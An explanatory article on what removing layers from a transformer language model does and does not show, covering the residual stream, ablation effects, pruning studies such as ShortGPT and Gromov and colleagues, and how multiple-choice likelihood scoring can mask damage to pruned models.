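# Why surviving layer removal does not show that a transformer layer does nothing

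## What does removing a layer from a transformer test?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, often 32 to 80 of them. The layers have the same design but different weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. "Layer" here means the two parts together.

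Layer removal deletes one or more layers from a trained model and connects the layers on either side. Engineers do this to make a model smaller and faster, and call it pruning. Researchers also do it to find out what a layer contributes. In several pruning experiments, models kept most of their scores on common benchmarks after losing many layers, which some readers took as proof that the missing layers did nothing. Whether the scores support that conclusion depends on what deleting a layer changes inside the model and what the benchmarks can detect.

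### The residual stream

At every token position, the model keeps a running vector, which can be thousands of numbers long. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned code for that token. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one score (a logit) per vocabulary token, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

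Write x_l for the state of the stream on entry to layer l, and f_l(x_l) for what the layer adds. Then

x_(l+1) = x_l + f_l(x_l)

and, for a model with L layers numbered from 0, the final state is the input plus the sum of all the layers' outputs:

x_L = x_0 + f_0(x_0) + f_1(x_1) + … + f_(L−1)(x_(L−1))

Written like this, the model is a long sum whose terms depend on each other. Each x_l contains everything that the earlier layers added, so removing one term changes all the terms after it. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-known pruning studies, explains that removing a term could have little effect only if the terms were numerous and independent.

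### What a deletion changes

Removing layer l amounts to setting f_l to zero, as *TELL-TALE* (2025) puts it, so that the state passes through unchanged. The next layer now receives x_l where it used to receive x_l + f_l(x_l). From this different input it computes a different output, and the layer after that receives a state that is off on both counts. With primes for the states in the shortened model, the change in the final state is

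x'_L − x_L = −f_l(x_l) + the sum, over all later layers k, of [f_k(x'_k) − f_k(x_k)]

The first term is the removed layer's contribution, and the sum is the change in what the later layers contribute. A benchmark score after the removal reflects both, so the score alone is not enough to separate them.

The second part arises because the later layers were trained on inputs that included the deleted layer's output, and deletion gives them unfamiliar inputs. Papers on repairing pruned models treat this mismatch as a separate problem. *Prune&Comp* (2025) reports that every layer of two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, increases the magnitude of the state that passes through it. The largest increase, in the early layers, exceeded 70 per cent. Removing a layer therefore gives the next one a smaller state than it received in training. *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) describes how the shift at the cut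 can propagate through the rest of the network. For the same reason, Gromov and colleagues expect a deletion near the input to do more harm than one near the output, since more layers come after it.

### How researchers score the result

Three yardsticks recur in this literature.

Likelihood scoring presents a question with a few possible answers and does not let the model write anything. For each answer, a program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens, one after another:

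log P(answer | question) = Σ log p(token_i | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

The answer with the highest total counts as the model's choice. Since every extra token lowers the total, many set-ups divide it by the answer's length. The candidate answers can be full texts, or just the letters A to D after a prompt that lists the texts. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral-7B on the same science questions in both formats, and it scored 50.1 per cent with full texts and 72.4 per cent with letters. Accuracy is all-or-nothing on each question. As Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, a rise in the correct answer's probability does not change the score until that answer overtakes the others. A fall likewise has no effect until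 another answer overtakes it.

In generation scoring, the model writes text, and a program extracts the answer and checks it. Each token is either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, and it becomes part of the input for the next token. Likelihood scoring gives usable measurements even for models that cannot write good text, which Biderman and colleagues count as an advantage. In a study of layer removal this is a risk, because a model that has lost the ability to write good text may still score well on it.

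Perplexity needs no questions at all. The model reads ordinary text, and at each of its N tokens one records the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token_i | all earlier tokens) )

A lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) reports a perplexity of 6.14 for the intact LLaMA-3 8B on a standard set of Wikipedia text, and 13.12 after a simple pruning method removed at least seven layers.

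### Ablation, direct effect and total effect

Layer removal is a type of ablation, an experiment in which a researcher replaces a component's output and records what changes. The component may be a whole layer, a single neuron, or one of the several attention heads that work in parallel. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, so removing a layer is zero ablation of the entire layer. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a collection of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on another text.

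Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies from text to text, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, whereas removing a layer also deletes what is constant. If a layer added the same vector on every input, mean ablation would have no effect, but removing the layer could do serious harm if later layers rely on that vector. Removal also sets the layer's contribution to zero, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls an arbitrary value to the model, with no reason to expect it to be neutral.

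Two quantities describe the outcome of an ablation, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define both with the tools of causal inference. The total effect is the change in an output score (they use the logit of the token that the intact model ranks first) when one ablates the component and lets everything after it respond. The direct effect is the change when one ablates the component but holds all other components at the values they had in the intact model. In the equation for x'_L − x_L above, the direct effect comes from the first term alone and the total effect from the whole right-hand side. (Models rescale the final state before they compute logits, and the correspondence requires holding that scale fixed.)

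A layer's direct and total effects on a prediction can differ greatly. A layer may add information at an early token position that a later attention part carries to the end of the text. Such a layer has no direct effect on the prediction there, but its total effect may be large. McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in the early layers of a 7-billion-parameter model tested on 1,209 factual prompts. In other cases, the total effect is smaller than the direct effect because later layers partly compensate for the removal, which researchers call self-repair. Deleting a layer and checking the model's score measures only the total effect.

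### Three things that "does nothing" can mean

The claim that a layer does nothing has at least three readings, and the evidence needed for each is different.

A layer is *inactive* if its output makes no difference to the intact model's computation. It could add zero on every input, or add something that no later computation uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines this idea formally by saying that a change v lies in the "behavioural null-space" of the later computation ψ if ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every state x in the set under study. The paper also cautions that a change can leave the final output the same and still alter what happens at an intermediate layer, so an unchanged output is weaker evidence of inactivity than an unchanged computation.

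A layer is *dispensable for a task* if removing it does not lower the model's score on that task. Dispensability depends on the model and the test as well as the layer, so the same layer can be dispensable for one task but not for another. *Skip-It?* (2025), a paper on models that handle both images and text, similarly distinguishes functional redundancy, which it defines with respect to a specific task, from geometric redundancy, where the layer barely changes its input.

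A layer is *replaceable* if removing it lowers a score and further training brings the score back. Replaceability therefore depends on the repair as well as the layer. A related kind of repair, which puts a fixed linear map in the gap without any training, changes which layers are best to remove. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, evaluated about 53,000 pruned models from four families with and without such a map. They found that the best layers to remove were scattered through the stack without the map but formed one contiguous block with it.

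A component can be dispensable or replaceable and still be active. Suppose a building has a main water pump and a spare that starts automatically when the pressure drops. When the caretaker removes the main pump, the spare starts and no tenant notices. The main pump was dispensable for supplying the tenants, but it had done all the pumping until it was removed. Now suppose there is no spare. The upper floors lose water until a plumber adjusts the small booster pumps on the landings. The main pump was replaceable, but it had still been moving the water. A caretaker who checked only the ground-floor tap, which runs on street pressure, would not have noticed that the upper floors had lost water.

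### The inference and its premises

Set out in full, the argument from survival to idleness runs as follows.

1. After the removal of a layer, the model's score on a test stayed the same.
2. If the score stayed the same, the removal did not damage the model.
3. If the removal did not damage the model, the layer's output made no difference in the intact model.

Conclusion: the layer is inactive.

The argument that a layer does nothing because the model survives its removal is valid, but it depends on three premises. The first is that removing the layer did not lower the model's score, which is false if the score fell and recovered only after retraining. The second is that the test would detect any damage, though a test can miss damage to abilities it doesn't measure. The third is that no other layer can compensate for the missing one.

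Philosophers of causation have long known the problem with premise 3. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies their standard example to neural networks: two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle would still break without one of the rocks, yet it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it. Mueller adds that when several components push a model's output in the same direction, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. In 2024 nobody had yet shown a case of simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model, though researchers had already documented backup components that take effect only after an ablation. Premise 3 is therefore unsafe as a general rule, but how often it fails, and by how much, is an empirical question.

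It would be unfair to attribute the whole argument to the pruning literature. Gromov and colleagues infer only that if removing a layer does not affect performance on common question-answering benchmarks, its weights are not necessary for storing the knowledge those questions require. This is close to saying that the layer is dispensable for a task, and it does not depend on premise 3.

### The reverse error

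A large drop in the score does not show that the removed layer did the task. If a model can no longer do arithmetic after losing a layer, the arithmetic may have happened in later layers, which may have failed because their input no longer resembled what they were trained on.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can harm a model's performance. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing gives later components a value that misleads them, or that conflicts with the rest of the model's state in a way that did not occur in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least harm. Like zero, any such constant carries no information about the input. They tested this on the attention heads and feed-forward networks of GPT-2 small, using sentences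 where the model has to name the correct one of two people. For the median component, the damage under the best constant was 11.1 per cent of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of that under resample ablation. Most of the damage measured by zero ablation therefore came from using zero as the replacement, rather than from losing the component's information. The experiment covers one small model, one task and parts of layers, so the percentages may not carry over to whole layers in large models.

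The evidence for whole layers is less direct. *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that rescaling the state at the cut, channel by channel, gives a lower perplexity than removal alone. This suggests that part of the damage came from a mismatch in scale between the state and the layers after the cut. But enlarging the state may have been part of what the removed layers did, in which case the rescaling restores a function and does not just correct an artefact of removal. The perplexity figures are compatible with either explanation.

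An abnormal internal state may also activate pathways that the model never uses on natural inputs, a case that Grant and colleagues call pernicious. This seems to be rare, at least in experiments that swap selected activations to produce a predicted answer. A follow-up, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), found that in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful swaps relied on individual units working outside their normal range. Deleting an entire layer is a cruder operation, so this result gives only limited reassurance about layer removal.

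## Which experiments made deep layers look unnecessary?

The idea that a trained network can lose whole layers and still work came from image recognition. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied image classifiers built from blocks that add their outputs to a running state, as transformer layers do. They trained a 110-layer network with 54 such blocks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, then deleted one block at a time without retraining. The error rate hardly changed, except when they deleted one of the few blocks that also shrink the image, which raised it modestly. VGG, an older design with no running state to carry the signal past a deleted layer, did no better than chance whichever layer they removed.

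Veit and colleagues explain this by treating the network as a collection of paths. The signal can pass through each block or around it, so n blocks give 2^n paths from input to output, and deleting a block removes half of them. Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks leaves about one path in a thousand (the paper mistakenly says one in a million), yet the error rate was still only about 0.2. Because the error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks, they compared the network to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged.

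Every member of an ensemble contributes to the average, so the claim that "not all transformations within a residual network are necessary" does not mean that the blocks do nothing.

### ShortGPT and Block Influence

Two preprints extended the finding to large language models in March 2024. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) first removed single layers from Llama2-7B and Baichuan2-7B, which each have 7 billion parameters. Some layers could be removed with little effect, mostly those in the middle and later parts of the stack, while removing the early layers or the last one tended to have a larger effect.

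To decide which layers to remove together, they defined a score called Block Influence. With x_l for the state on entry to layer l and x_(l+1) for the state on leaving it,

BI_l = 1 − average of [ (x_l · x_(l+1)) / (|x_l| |x_(l+1)|) ]

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two states. The average is taken over the tokens of a calibration set, which consists of passages from a collection of books. A layer that leaves the direction of the state unchanged scores 0. ShortGPT ranks the layers by this score and deletes the lowest, with no training afterwards. The method relies on the disputable assumption that a layer contributes little if it barely changes the state's direction.

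The last layer did not fit the pattern. Men and colleagues argued mathematically that deeper layers should be more redundant, yet removing the last layer of Llama2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only its feed-forward network raised perplexity to 12.35, and removing only its attention part raised it to 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest that the final feed-forward network acts as part of the output step that turns the state into token scores.

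In the main experiment, they removed about a quarter of the parameters from each of four models and ran 13 tests. The average score after removal was 86.3 per cent of the original for Llama2-7B, 91.6 per cent for Llama2-13B, 85.1 per cent for Baichuan2-7B and 87.4 per cent for Baichuan2-13B. Individual tests varied far more than these averages suggest:

| Test | Llama2-7B, intact | Llama2-7B, pruned | Llama2-13B, intact | Llama2-13B, pruned |
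|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.39 | 43.96 | 55.00 | 54.69 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 71.62 | 74.71 | 82.39 | 62.48 |
| C3 (Chinese reading comprehension) | 43.56 | 39.62 | 47.51 | 46.90 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 71.26 | 53.02 | 74.78 | 66.64 |
| XSum (writing summaries) | 19.40 | 0.67 | 23.45 | 17.59 |
| Average of all 13 | 47.78 | 41.24 | 55.14 | 50.53 |

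The paper's introduction highlights MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects. It reports that Llama2-13B scored 52.2 after losing 10 of its 40 layers, down from 55.0, while the results table gives 54.69 for the pruned model. The loss is small by either figure, but the same model lost 20 points on BoolQ, and Llama2-7B almost entirely lost the ability to write summaries.

Men and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that removing layers hurts generative tasks more than multiple-choice ones. They speculate that errors accumulate as the model generates text. They say the 7-billion-parameter models' scores fell nearly to zero on XSum and C3, but the table shows this only for XSum. When they replaced the missing layers of Llama2-7B with small feed-forward networks and trained again, the XSum score recovered to 4.89, a quarter of its original level.

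In a further experiment, Men and colleagues removed 9 of the 32 layers from a copy of Llama2-7B with compressed weights. MMLU rose slightly, from 43.17 to 43.35, but perplexity rose from 8.03 to 40.78, which means the model became much worse at predicting text. A reader who saw only the MMLU scores would conclude that the nine layers did nothing.

The paper also extends the claim to non-transformer models and suggests that redundancy is universal among current language models. At 25 per cent pruning, Mamba-2.8B kept 90.4 per cent of its average score and RWKV-7B kept 73.2 per cent. The Mamba figure is less impressive than it looks, because on four of the tests, all with four options per question, the intact model scored about chance (between 24.9 and 26.3 per cent). Layer removal could hardly lower those scores, but they still count towards the percentage retained.

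### Removing a block and retraining

Gromov and colleagues were finishing their own preprint when ShortGPT appeared. Their study covered seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers: three sizes of Llama-2, two of Qwen, Mistral-7B and Phi-2. Where ShortGPT scores each layer separately, their method looks for a block of n neighbouring layers whose input and output are alike, using the angular distance

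d(x_l, x_(l+n)) = (1/π) × arccos[ (x_l · x_(l+n)) / (|x_l| |x_(l+n)|) ]

They measured it at the last token of each text, the only position whose state depends on the whole text, and averaged over many texts. The distance is 0 when the two states point the same way, 0.5 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are opposite. Like Block Influence, it ignores the states' lengths. For example, if the cosine between the two states is 0.95, the state has turned by about 18 degrees, the Block Influence is 0.05 and the angular distance is 0.10.

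For a given block size n, the method computes this distance for every possible starting layer, deletes the block with the smallest distance, and connects the layers on either side. Gromov and colleagues deleted a single block because scattered deletions would create a mismatch at every gap.

The researchers then gave each shortened model recovery training, which they call healing. They trained it for 5,000 steps on C4, a large collection of web text, using 164 million tokens for models of up to 7 billion parameters and 328 million for larger ones. To save memory, they compressed the existing weights to 4 bits, kept them fixed, and trained only small matrices added to the feed-forward networks. Llama-2's original training used more than 2 trillion tokens, so healing used less than 0.02 per cent as much text.

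On MMLU, accuracy stayed roughly flat as the deleted block grew and then dropped sharply to the 25 per cent that guessing earns. The drop came at very different points:

- 45 to 55 per cent of layers removed for the Llama-2 models (36 to 44 of the 80 layers in the largest)
- 35 per cent for Mistral-7B
- 25 per cent for Phi-2
- 20 per cent for the Qwen models

The paper's best-known summary, that a model can lose half its layers, therefore describes Llama-2 but not the two Qwen models, which failed after losing about a fifth. Gromov and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they did not test. Larger models may have more layers to spare, or smaller ones may have had more training for their size, which would leave less redundancy in their weights.

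Accuracy on BoolQ followed a curve of the same shape, but recovery training mattered more there than on MMLU, where it brought only a modest gain. The flat stretch on BoolQ is therefore partly a result of that training. After recovery training, accuracy held steady and then collapsed as more layers were removed, but the loss on ordinary text rose smoothly, so flat accuracy does not mean that the model's predictions stayed the same.

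### Dropping the deepest layers

In most of these models, the most similar blocks were deep in the stack, but never at the very end. Gromov and colleagues therefore tried a simpler rule on Llama-2-70B. They kept the last layer and deleted the n layers just before it, without measuring similarity.

Before recovery training, accuracy on MMLU and BoolQ fell quickly towards chance under this rule, and the loss rose steeply even after small deletions. After recovery training, the results nearly matched those of the similarity-based method. Gromov and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the training repairs the connection between the remaining layers rather than teaching the model new knowledge, which is plausible because the training used so little text.

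The experiment also shows that whether a layer looks unnecessary depends on whether the model is repaired after the layer is removed. Llama-2-70B fails on MMLU when it loses the layers just below the last one and is not repaired, so it needs those layers for that benchmark. A short repair restores its performance, so the layers are replaceable. Neither result suggests that they were inactive in the intact model.

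In ShortGPT, Men and colleagues removed the deepest layers first, without recovery training. MMLU scores held up well, but perplexity was relatively poor. The two papers therefore differ on how well MMLU scores survive deep-first removal without recovery training. They also used different models, and only Gromov and colleagues always kept the last layer.

### What the authors concluded

Gromov and colleagues narrowed their claim in later versions of their paper. In the March 2024 preprint, they reasoned that if large blocks of layers can be removed with minimal effect on performance, those layers are "likely not very important". They suggested that training may fail to make proper use of the deeper layers, or that the shallow layers may play a critical role in storing knowledge. They also asked whether accuracy on other tasks would decline at different depths, which they had not tested.

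The abstract of a workshop version later that year describes such parameters as "likely not useful for storing knowledge". The 2025 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, limits the claim further, to the knowledge needed to answer those questions.

In the ICLR version, Gromov and colleagues also ask whether the deeper layers are "entirely useless", a question the preprint had left open. They ran three more tests on Llama-2-70B. Accuracy fell with any amount of pruning on both GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and HellaSwag. The third test used MMLU again, but had the model write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). The accuracy curve stayed flat, as it had in the original MMLU test.

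HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test, so its decline shows that the choice of questions matters as well as the format. ShortGPT reports a similar difference between tests, with Llama2-7B losing 18 points on HellaSwag and less than 2 on MMLU. The chain-of-thought result also supports this, since the model had to write text and its score still held. But the intact model scored only about 43 per cent in that format, against about 69 per cent when it answered directly. The chain-of-thought prompt is therefore a poor measure of what the model can do, and the flat curve is weak evidence that its reasoning survived.

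Gromov and colleagues conclude from these results that the shallow layers probably store and retrieve knowledge, while the deeper ones matter for "higher-level computations such as mathematical reasoning". Their conclusion contradicts the view that the deep layers do nothing. It also goes further than the experiments justify, because a lower score on GSM8K does not show that the removed layers did the mathematics. Scores also fell on HellaSwag, which contains very little mathematics.

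### How later papers shortened the results

Readers who concluded from ShortGPT's abstract that some layers do little were repeating what Men and colleagues had written. The paper's subtitle is *Layers in Large Language Models are More Redundant Than You Expect*, and Men and colleagues wrote in the abstract that some layers "contribute minimally to overall network functionality". Their warning about generative tasks comes near the end of the paper.

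In an appendix, Gromov and colleagues write that ShortGPT could prune about 28 per cent of Llama-2 7B's layers with minimal impact on performance on MMLU, its Chinese counterpart CMMLU, and a Chinese inference test called CMNLI. They count this as independent support for their view that deep layers are not critical for storing knowledge. In ShortGPT's table, none of these three scores fell by more than 1.5 points, but the average over all 13 tests fell by 14 per cent.

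By the end of 2024, the qualification was missing from at least one prominent place. *Mix-LN* (Li, Yin and Liu, 2024) proposes rearranging a transformer's normalisation steps, which rescale the state before or after each computation. Its abstract starts from the premise that deeper layers "can be pruned without affecting overall performance". The introduction softens this to "without notably affecting the model's overall capabilities" and cites both preprints for the complete removal of layers.

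Neither preprint supports the word "overall". One tested question answering and next-token prediction, and the other recorded a near-total loss of summarisation in two of its four models. Li and colleagues checked Llama2-7B themselves by removing one layer at a time, but scored only MMLU. They argue that a flaw in training makes deep layers less useful than they could be. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Li and both colleagues co-wrote, more mildly describes nearly half of the layers as "less effective than expected".

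A citation can also attach a number to the wrong measurement. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) write that Gromov and colleagues "remove up to 50% of layers with small perplexity loss". The 50% figure came from question-answering accuracy. The loss stayed close to its original level only after recovery training, which the citation omits. The ICLR version of the paper by Gromov and colleagues presents the loss as not robust to pruning.

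Gahtan and colleagues compute a single number for how many distinguishable states a model passes through. For models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, it came out between 1.15 and 2.30. They caution that a low value is "not direct evidence of underuse" and does not show that a model uses only one or two layers, because the number would stay below 2 even if every layer added something unrelated to all the others.

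A popular summary of the paper is even less precise. In it, IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics that supported one of Gromov's co-authors, compares the pruned model to a skyscraper that has lost floors 30 to 65 and still "passes every safety inspection you throw at it". IAIFI also asks what would follow if most of the layers "aren't actually doing much". The summary describes the ICLR version of the paper, in which the model's scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell as soon as any layers were removed.

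*Transformers Get Stable* (2024), a theoretical paper on how signals grow with depth, reports the same result as "minimal degradation in performance on Question Answering tasks" and infers that the deeper parameters are less effective. The short qualification "on Question Answering tasks" lets readers see what kind of test the evidence covers.

"Redundancy" has since become a standard term in pruning research, where it often means only that a method can delete a layer with an acceptable loss of performance. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) cites ShortGPT, among others, as "suggesting significant redundancy across network depth", and then finds that the location of the redundancy depends on the model's architecture. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a paper on models for three-dimensional vision, presents a stronger challenge in its literature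 review. It cites experiments by Kim and colleagues on Llama and Qwen models, in which changing the calibration objective could substantially change which layers looked redundant. If different objectives identify different redundant layers in the same trained model, redundancy cannot be a property of its layers alone.

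## Why can a multiple-choice score stay the same when the model is damaged?

Much of the evidence that deep layers are unnecessary comes from multiple-choice tests, especially the flat MMLU curves reported by Gromov and colleagues. These tests are usually scored by likelihood, which means a model's predictions can change a great deal without changing which questions it gets right. When those questions do change, the gains and losses can cancel in the total score.

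### From probabilities to a mark

In the letter format of MMLU, the prompt ends with "Answer:". The scoring program runs the model once and gets a probability for every token in the vocabulary, about 152,000 in the Qwen3 models. It then compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters.

Suppose the correct answer is A. The invented numbers below give the predictions of an intact model and of two damaged ones.

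| | Intact | Damaged: less certain | Damaged: off format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.0070 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.0015 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.0010 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.0005 |
| All other tokens | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Mark | right | right | right |
| Loss on A, in nats | 0.36 | 1.20 | 4.96 |

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of A, measured in nats. In the second column the loss has more than tripled, and A's lead over B has shrunk from 55 percentage points to 2. The damaged model is close to guessing, since its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 1.37 nats, and four equally likely options would give 1.39. If the program sampled a letter from these probabilities, the intact model would be right 70 per cent of the time and the damaged one 30 per cent. But likelihood scoring always picks the most probable letter, which is A for both models,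 so both get full marks.

In the third column, the four answer letters together have only 1 per cent of the probability. Their proportions are the same as in the intact model, so the score is the same. But if this model had to write its answer, it would begin with something other than one of those letters 99 times out of 100.

A similar problem affects the version that scores the full text of each option. Suppose the three tokens of an answer get the probabilities 0.02, 0.9 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it. The model would probably not have started the answer this way if it were generating text itself, but here the program supplies the first token, and the model predicts the rest well. The answer still wins if the other options score lower.

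### Picking an answer and writing it

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, measured how often pruning damages one of these two abilities but not the other. They asked Qwen3-8B 200 questions in each of nine languages, and each question came with a passage to read. The model answered every question twice, once by writing a short answer and once by likelihood scoring over four options. They then pruned the model with WANDA, which set half of its individual weights to zero, and repeated the questions. The experiment compares scoring methods and is only indirect evidence about layer removal, because WANDA leaves every layer in place.

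The intact model answered some questions correctly both as multiple choice and in writing. On 28.1 per cent of these, the pruned model still picked the right option but could no longer write the answer. The share was 12 per cent in English, 39 per cent in Swahili and 50 per cent in Bengali. On the questions it could no longer answer in writing, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 among the model's predictions, near the top but no longer first. On a smaller set of questions, pruning lowered accuracy with greedy decoding from 46.9 to 37.8 per cent. When the researchers sampled ten answers per question, at least one was correct for 57.0 per cent of questions before pruning and 56.3 per cent after.

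Some of the lost answers may not have been wrong. Wen and colleagues marked written answers by checking whether they contained the reference answer. In their leading example, the question is when the Azores were discovered, and the reference answer is "Around 1427". The pruned model wrote "the 15th century", which is less precise but agrees with the reference, and this counted as a failure. The wrong options were also fairly easy to reject, because they were answers to other questions. But accuracy fell by a similar amount after pruning when they were replaced with similarly spelled ones, from 85.0 to 82.1 per cent, compared with 90.0 to 86.8 per cent with the standard options.

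The gap between the formats does not appear in every model. Wen and colleagues found it in Mistral-7B-Instruct, Phi-3-mini, and the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. In smaller Qwen3 models, pruning lowered multiple-choice accuracy at least as much as accuracy in writing, so a multiple-choice test would have detected the damage.

### The same questions scored three ways

The most direct comparison for layer removal comes from Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*. They removed single layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, without recovery training, and scored each shortened model on MMLU in three ways. Two used likelihood scoring, either comparing the likelihoods of the answer options or measuring how probable the answer was as a continuation of the text. In the third, the model wrote until it reached a final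 answer.

Under both forms of likelihood scoring, only removing the earliest layers greatly reduced accuracy. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deeper layers also reduced accuracy substantially. The models, benchmark and removed layers were the same, so the difference must come from how the researchers posed and marked the questions. With likelihood scoring alone, most layers in either model would have looked unnecessary for MMLU.

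Song and colleagues attribute the losses in writing to weaker reasoning and coherence, but the same drop would appear if the model still reached the right answer and stopped putting it in the expected form. Their result also differs from that of Gromov and colleagues, who found that the MMLU score with written reasoning stayed flat as layers were removed, although that score was low to begin with and the model had been given recovery training.

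Song and colleagues again had the models write out their answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. Removing layer 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B caused especially large losses, more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. Layer 35 is the model's last layer. ShortGPT's results on Llama2-7B suggest that the last layer often matters for producing any kind of output, so the loss is weak evidence that layer 35 does mathematics. Even so, removing a single layer can evidently ruin performance on a written test. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing one layer from each of three other models sharply lowered their scores on GSM8K and a programming test, while their scores for writing summaries stayed largely stable.

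The paper by Song and colleagues also concludes that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in shallow layers, while reasoning depends on deeper ones. The evidence for the first half of this claim comes largely from likelihood scoring:

- On HellaSwag, where the model picks a plausible continuation, removing early layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B cost up to 30 points of standard accuracy. Removing middle or late layers cost almost nothing.
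- On a retrieval task, where the model has to find the value paired with a given key, removing one of the first few layers cost up to 80 points. Later removals had almost no effect.

The evidence about reasoning comes mainly from GSM8K, which was scored by generation, so the comparison between knowledge and reasoning is also a comparison between two scoring methods. The paper warns that likelihood scoring substantially underestimates how fragile a shortened model is. Two of its other results suggest that the scoring method is part of the explanation. MathQA is a mathematics test, but under likelihood scoring no layer removal lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's score by more than 8 points. Scores on MMLU, which is largely a test of knowledge, depended on deeper layers too when the model had to generate its answers. Separating the effect of the task from the effect of the scoring method would require scoring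 the retrieval task by generation and checking whether the later layers still looked dispensable.

### How the options reach the top

To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a model has to give the permitted answers high probability and rank the correct one first. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) studied at which layers each of these happens. They used a tuned lens, a small trained map for each layer that converts the model's internal state at that layer into a prediction of the next token. They tracked the average rank of each permitted answer in four models, from GPT2-XL to Llama3-8B, on MMLU and three other tasks with fixed answers, including a sentiment test where the answer is "positive" or "negative".

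The permitted answers rose to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the network, then stayed there but changed order in the second half. On MMLU, the top-ranked letter in Pythia-6.9B kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment test, "positive" ranked first on average until the last layer.

Lens readings can be wrong, so Gupta and colleagues checked the result by activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. They took the state at a given layer while the model processed a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered an MMLU question. The model still produced one of the letters A to D after a swap in the early layers, but it produced "positive" or "negative" after a swap in the later layers. In three of the four models, this change occurred at about the depth indicated by the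 lens. In Llama3-8B, the depth indicated by the lens was too late, partly because "neutral", which was not a permitted answer, ranked among the top candidates.

With likelihood scoring, the model doesn't need to do the first of these two jobs, ranking the permitted answers above all other outputs, because the program compares only the permitted answers. Damage to that ability, as in the third column of the table above, doesn't change the score as long as the model still ranks the options in the same order.

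The second job should still affect the score. If the later layers choose between the letters, removing them should make the model guess or repeat one letter, which is hard to reconcile with flat MMLU curves. But the experiments do not establish that the later layers make the choice. An average rank does not show at which layer the correct letter moves ahead of the others on a particular question. The patching test recorded whether the output was a letter or a sentiment word, and either can occur whether or not the model has already selected an answer at that depth. Gromov and colleagues also studied mostly different models and retrained them after removing layers, which may have restored the ability to choose.

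### Answer flips

A score can also stay almost the same while the marks on many individual questions change. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After losing some layers, it gets 100 of those 700 wrong but gets 90 of the other 300 right. Its score falls only from 70 to 69 per cent, even though 19 per cent of the marks have changed and the model now gets wrong one in seven of the questions it used to get right.

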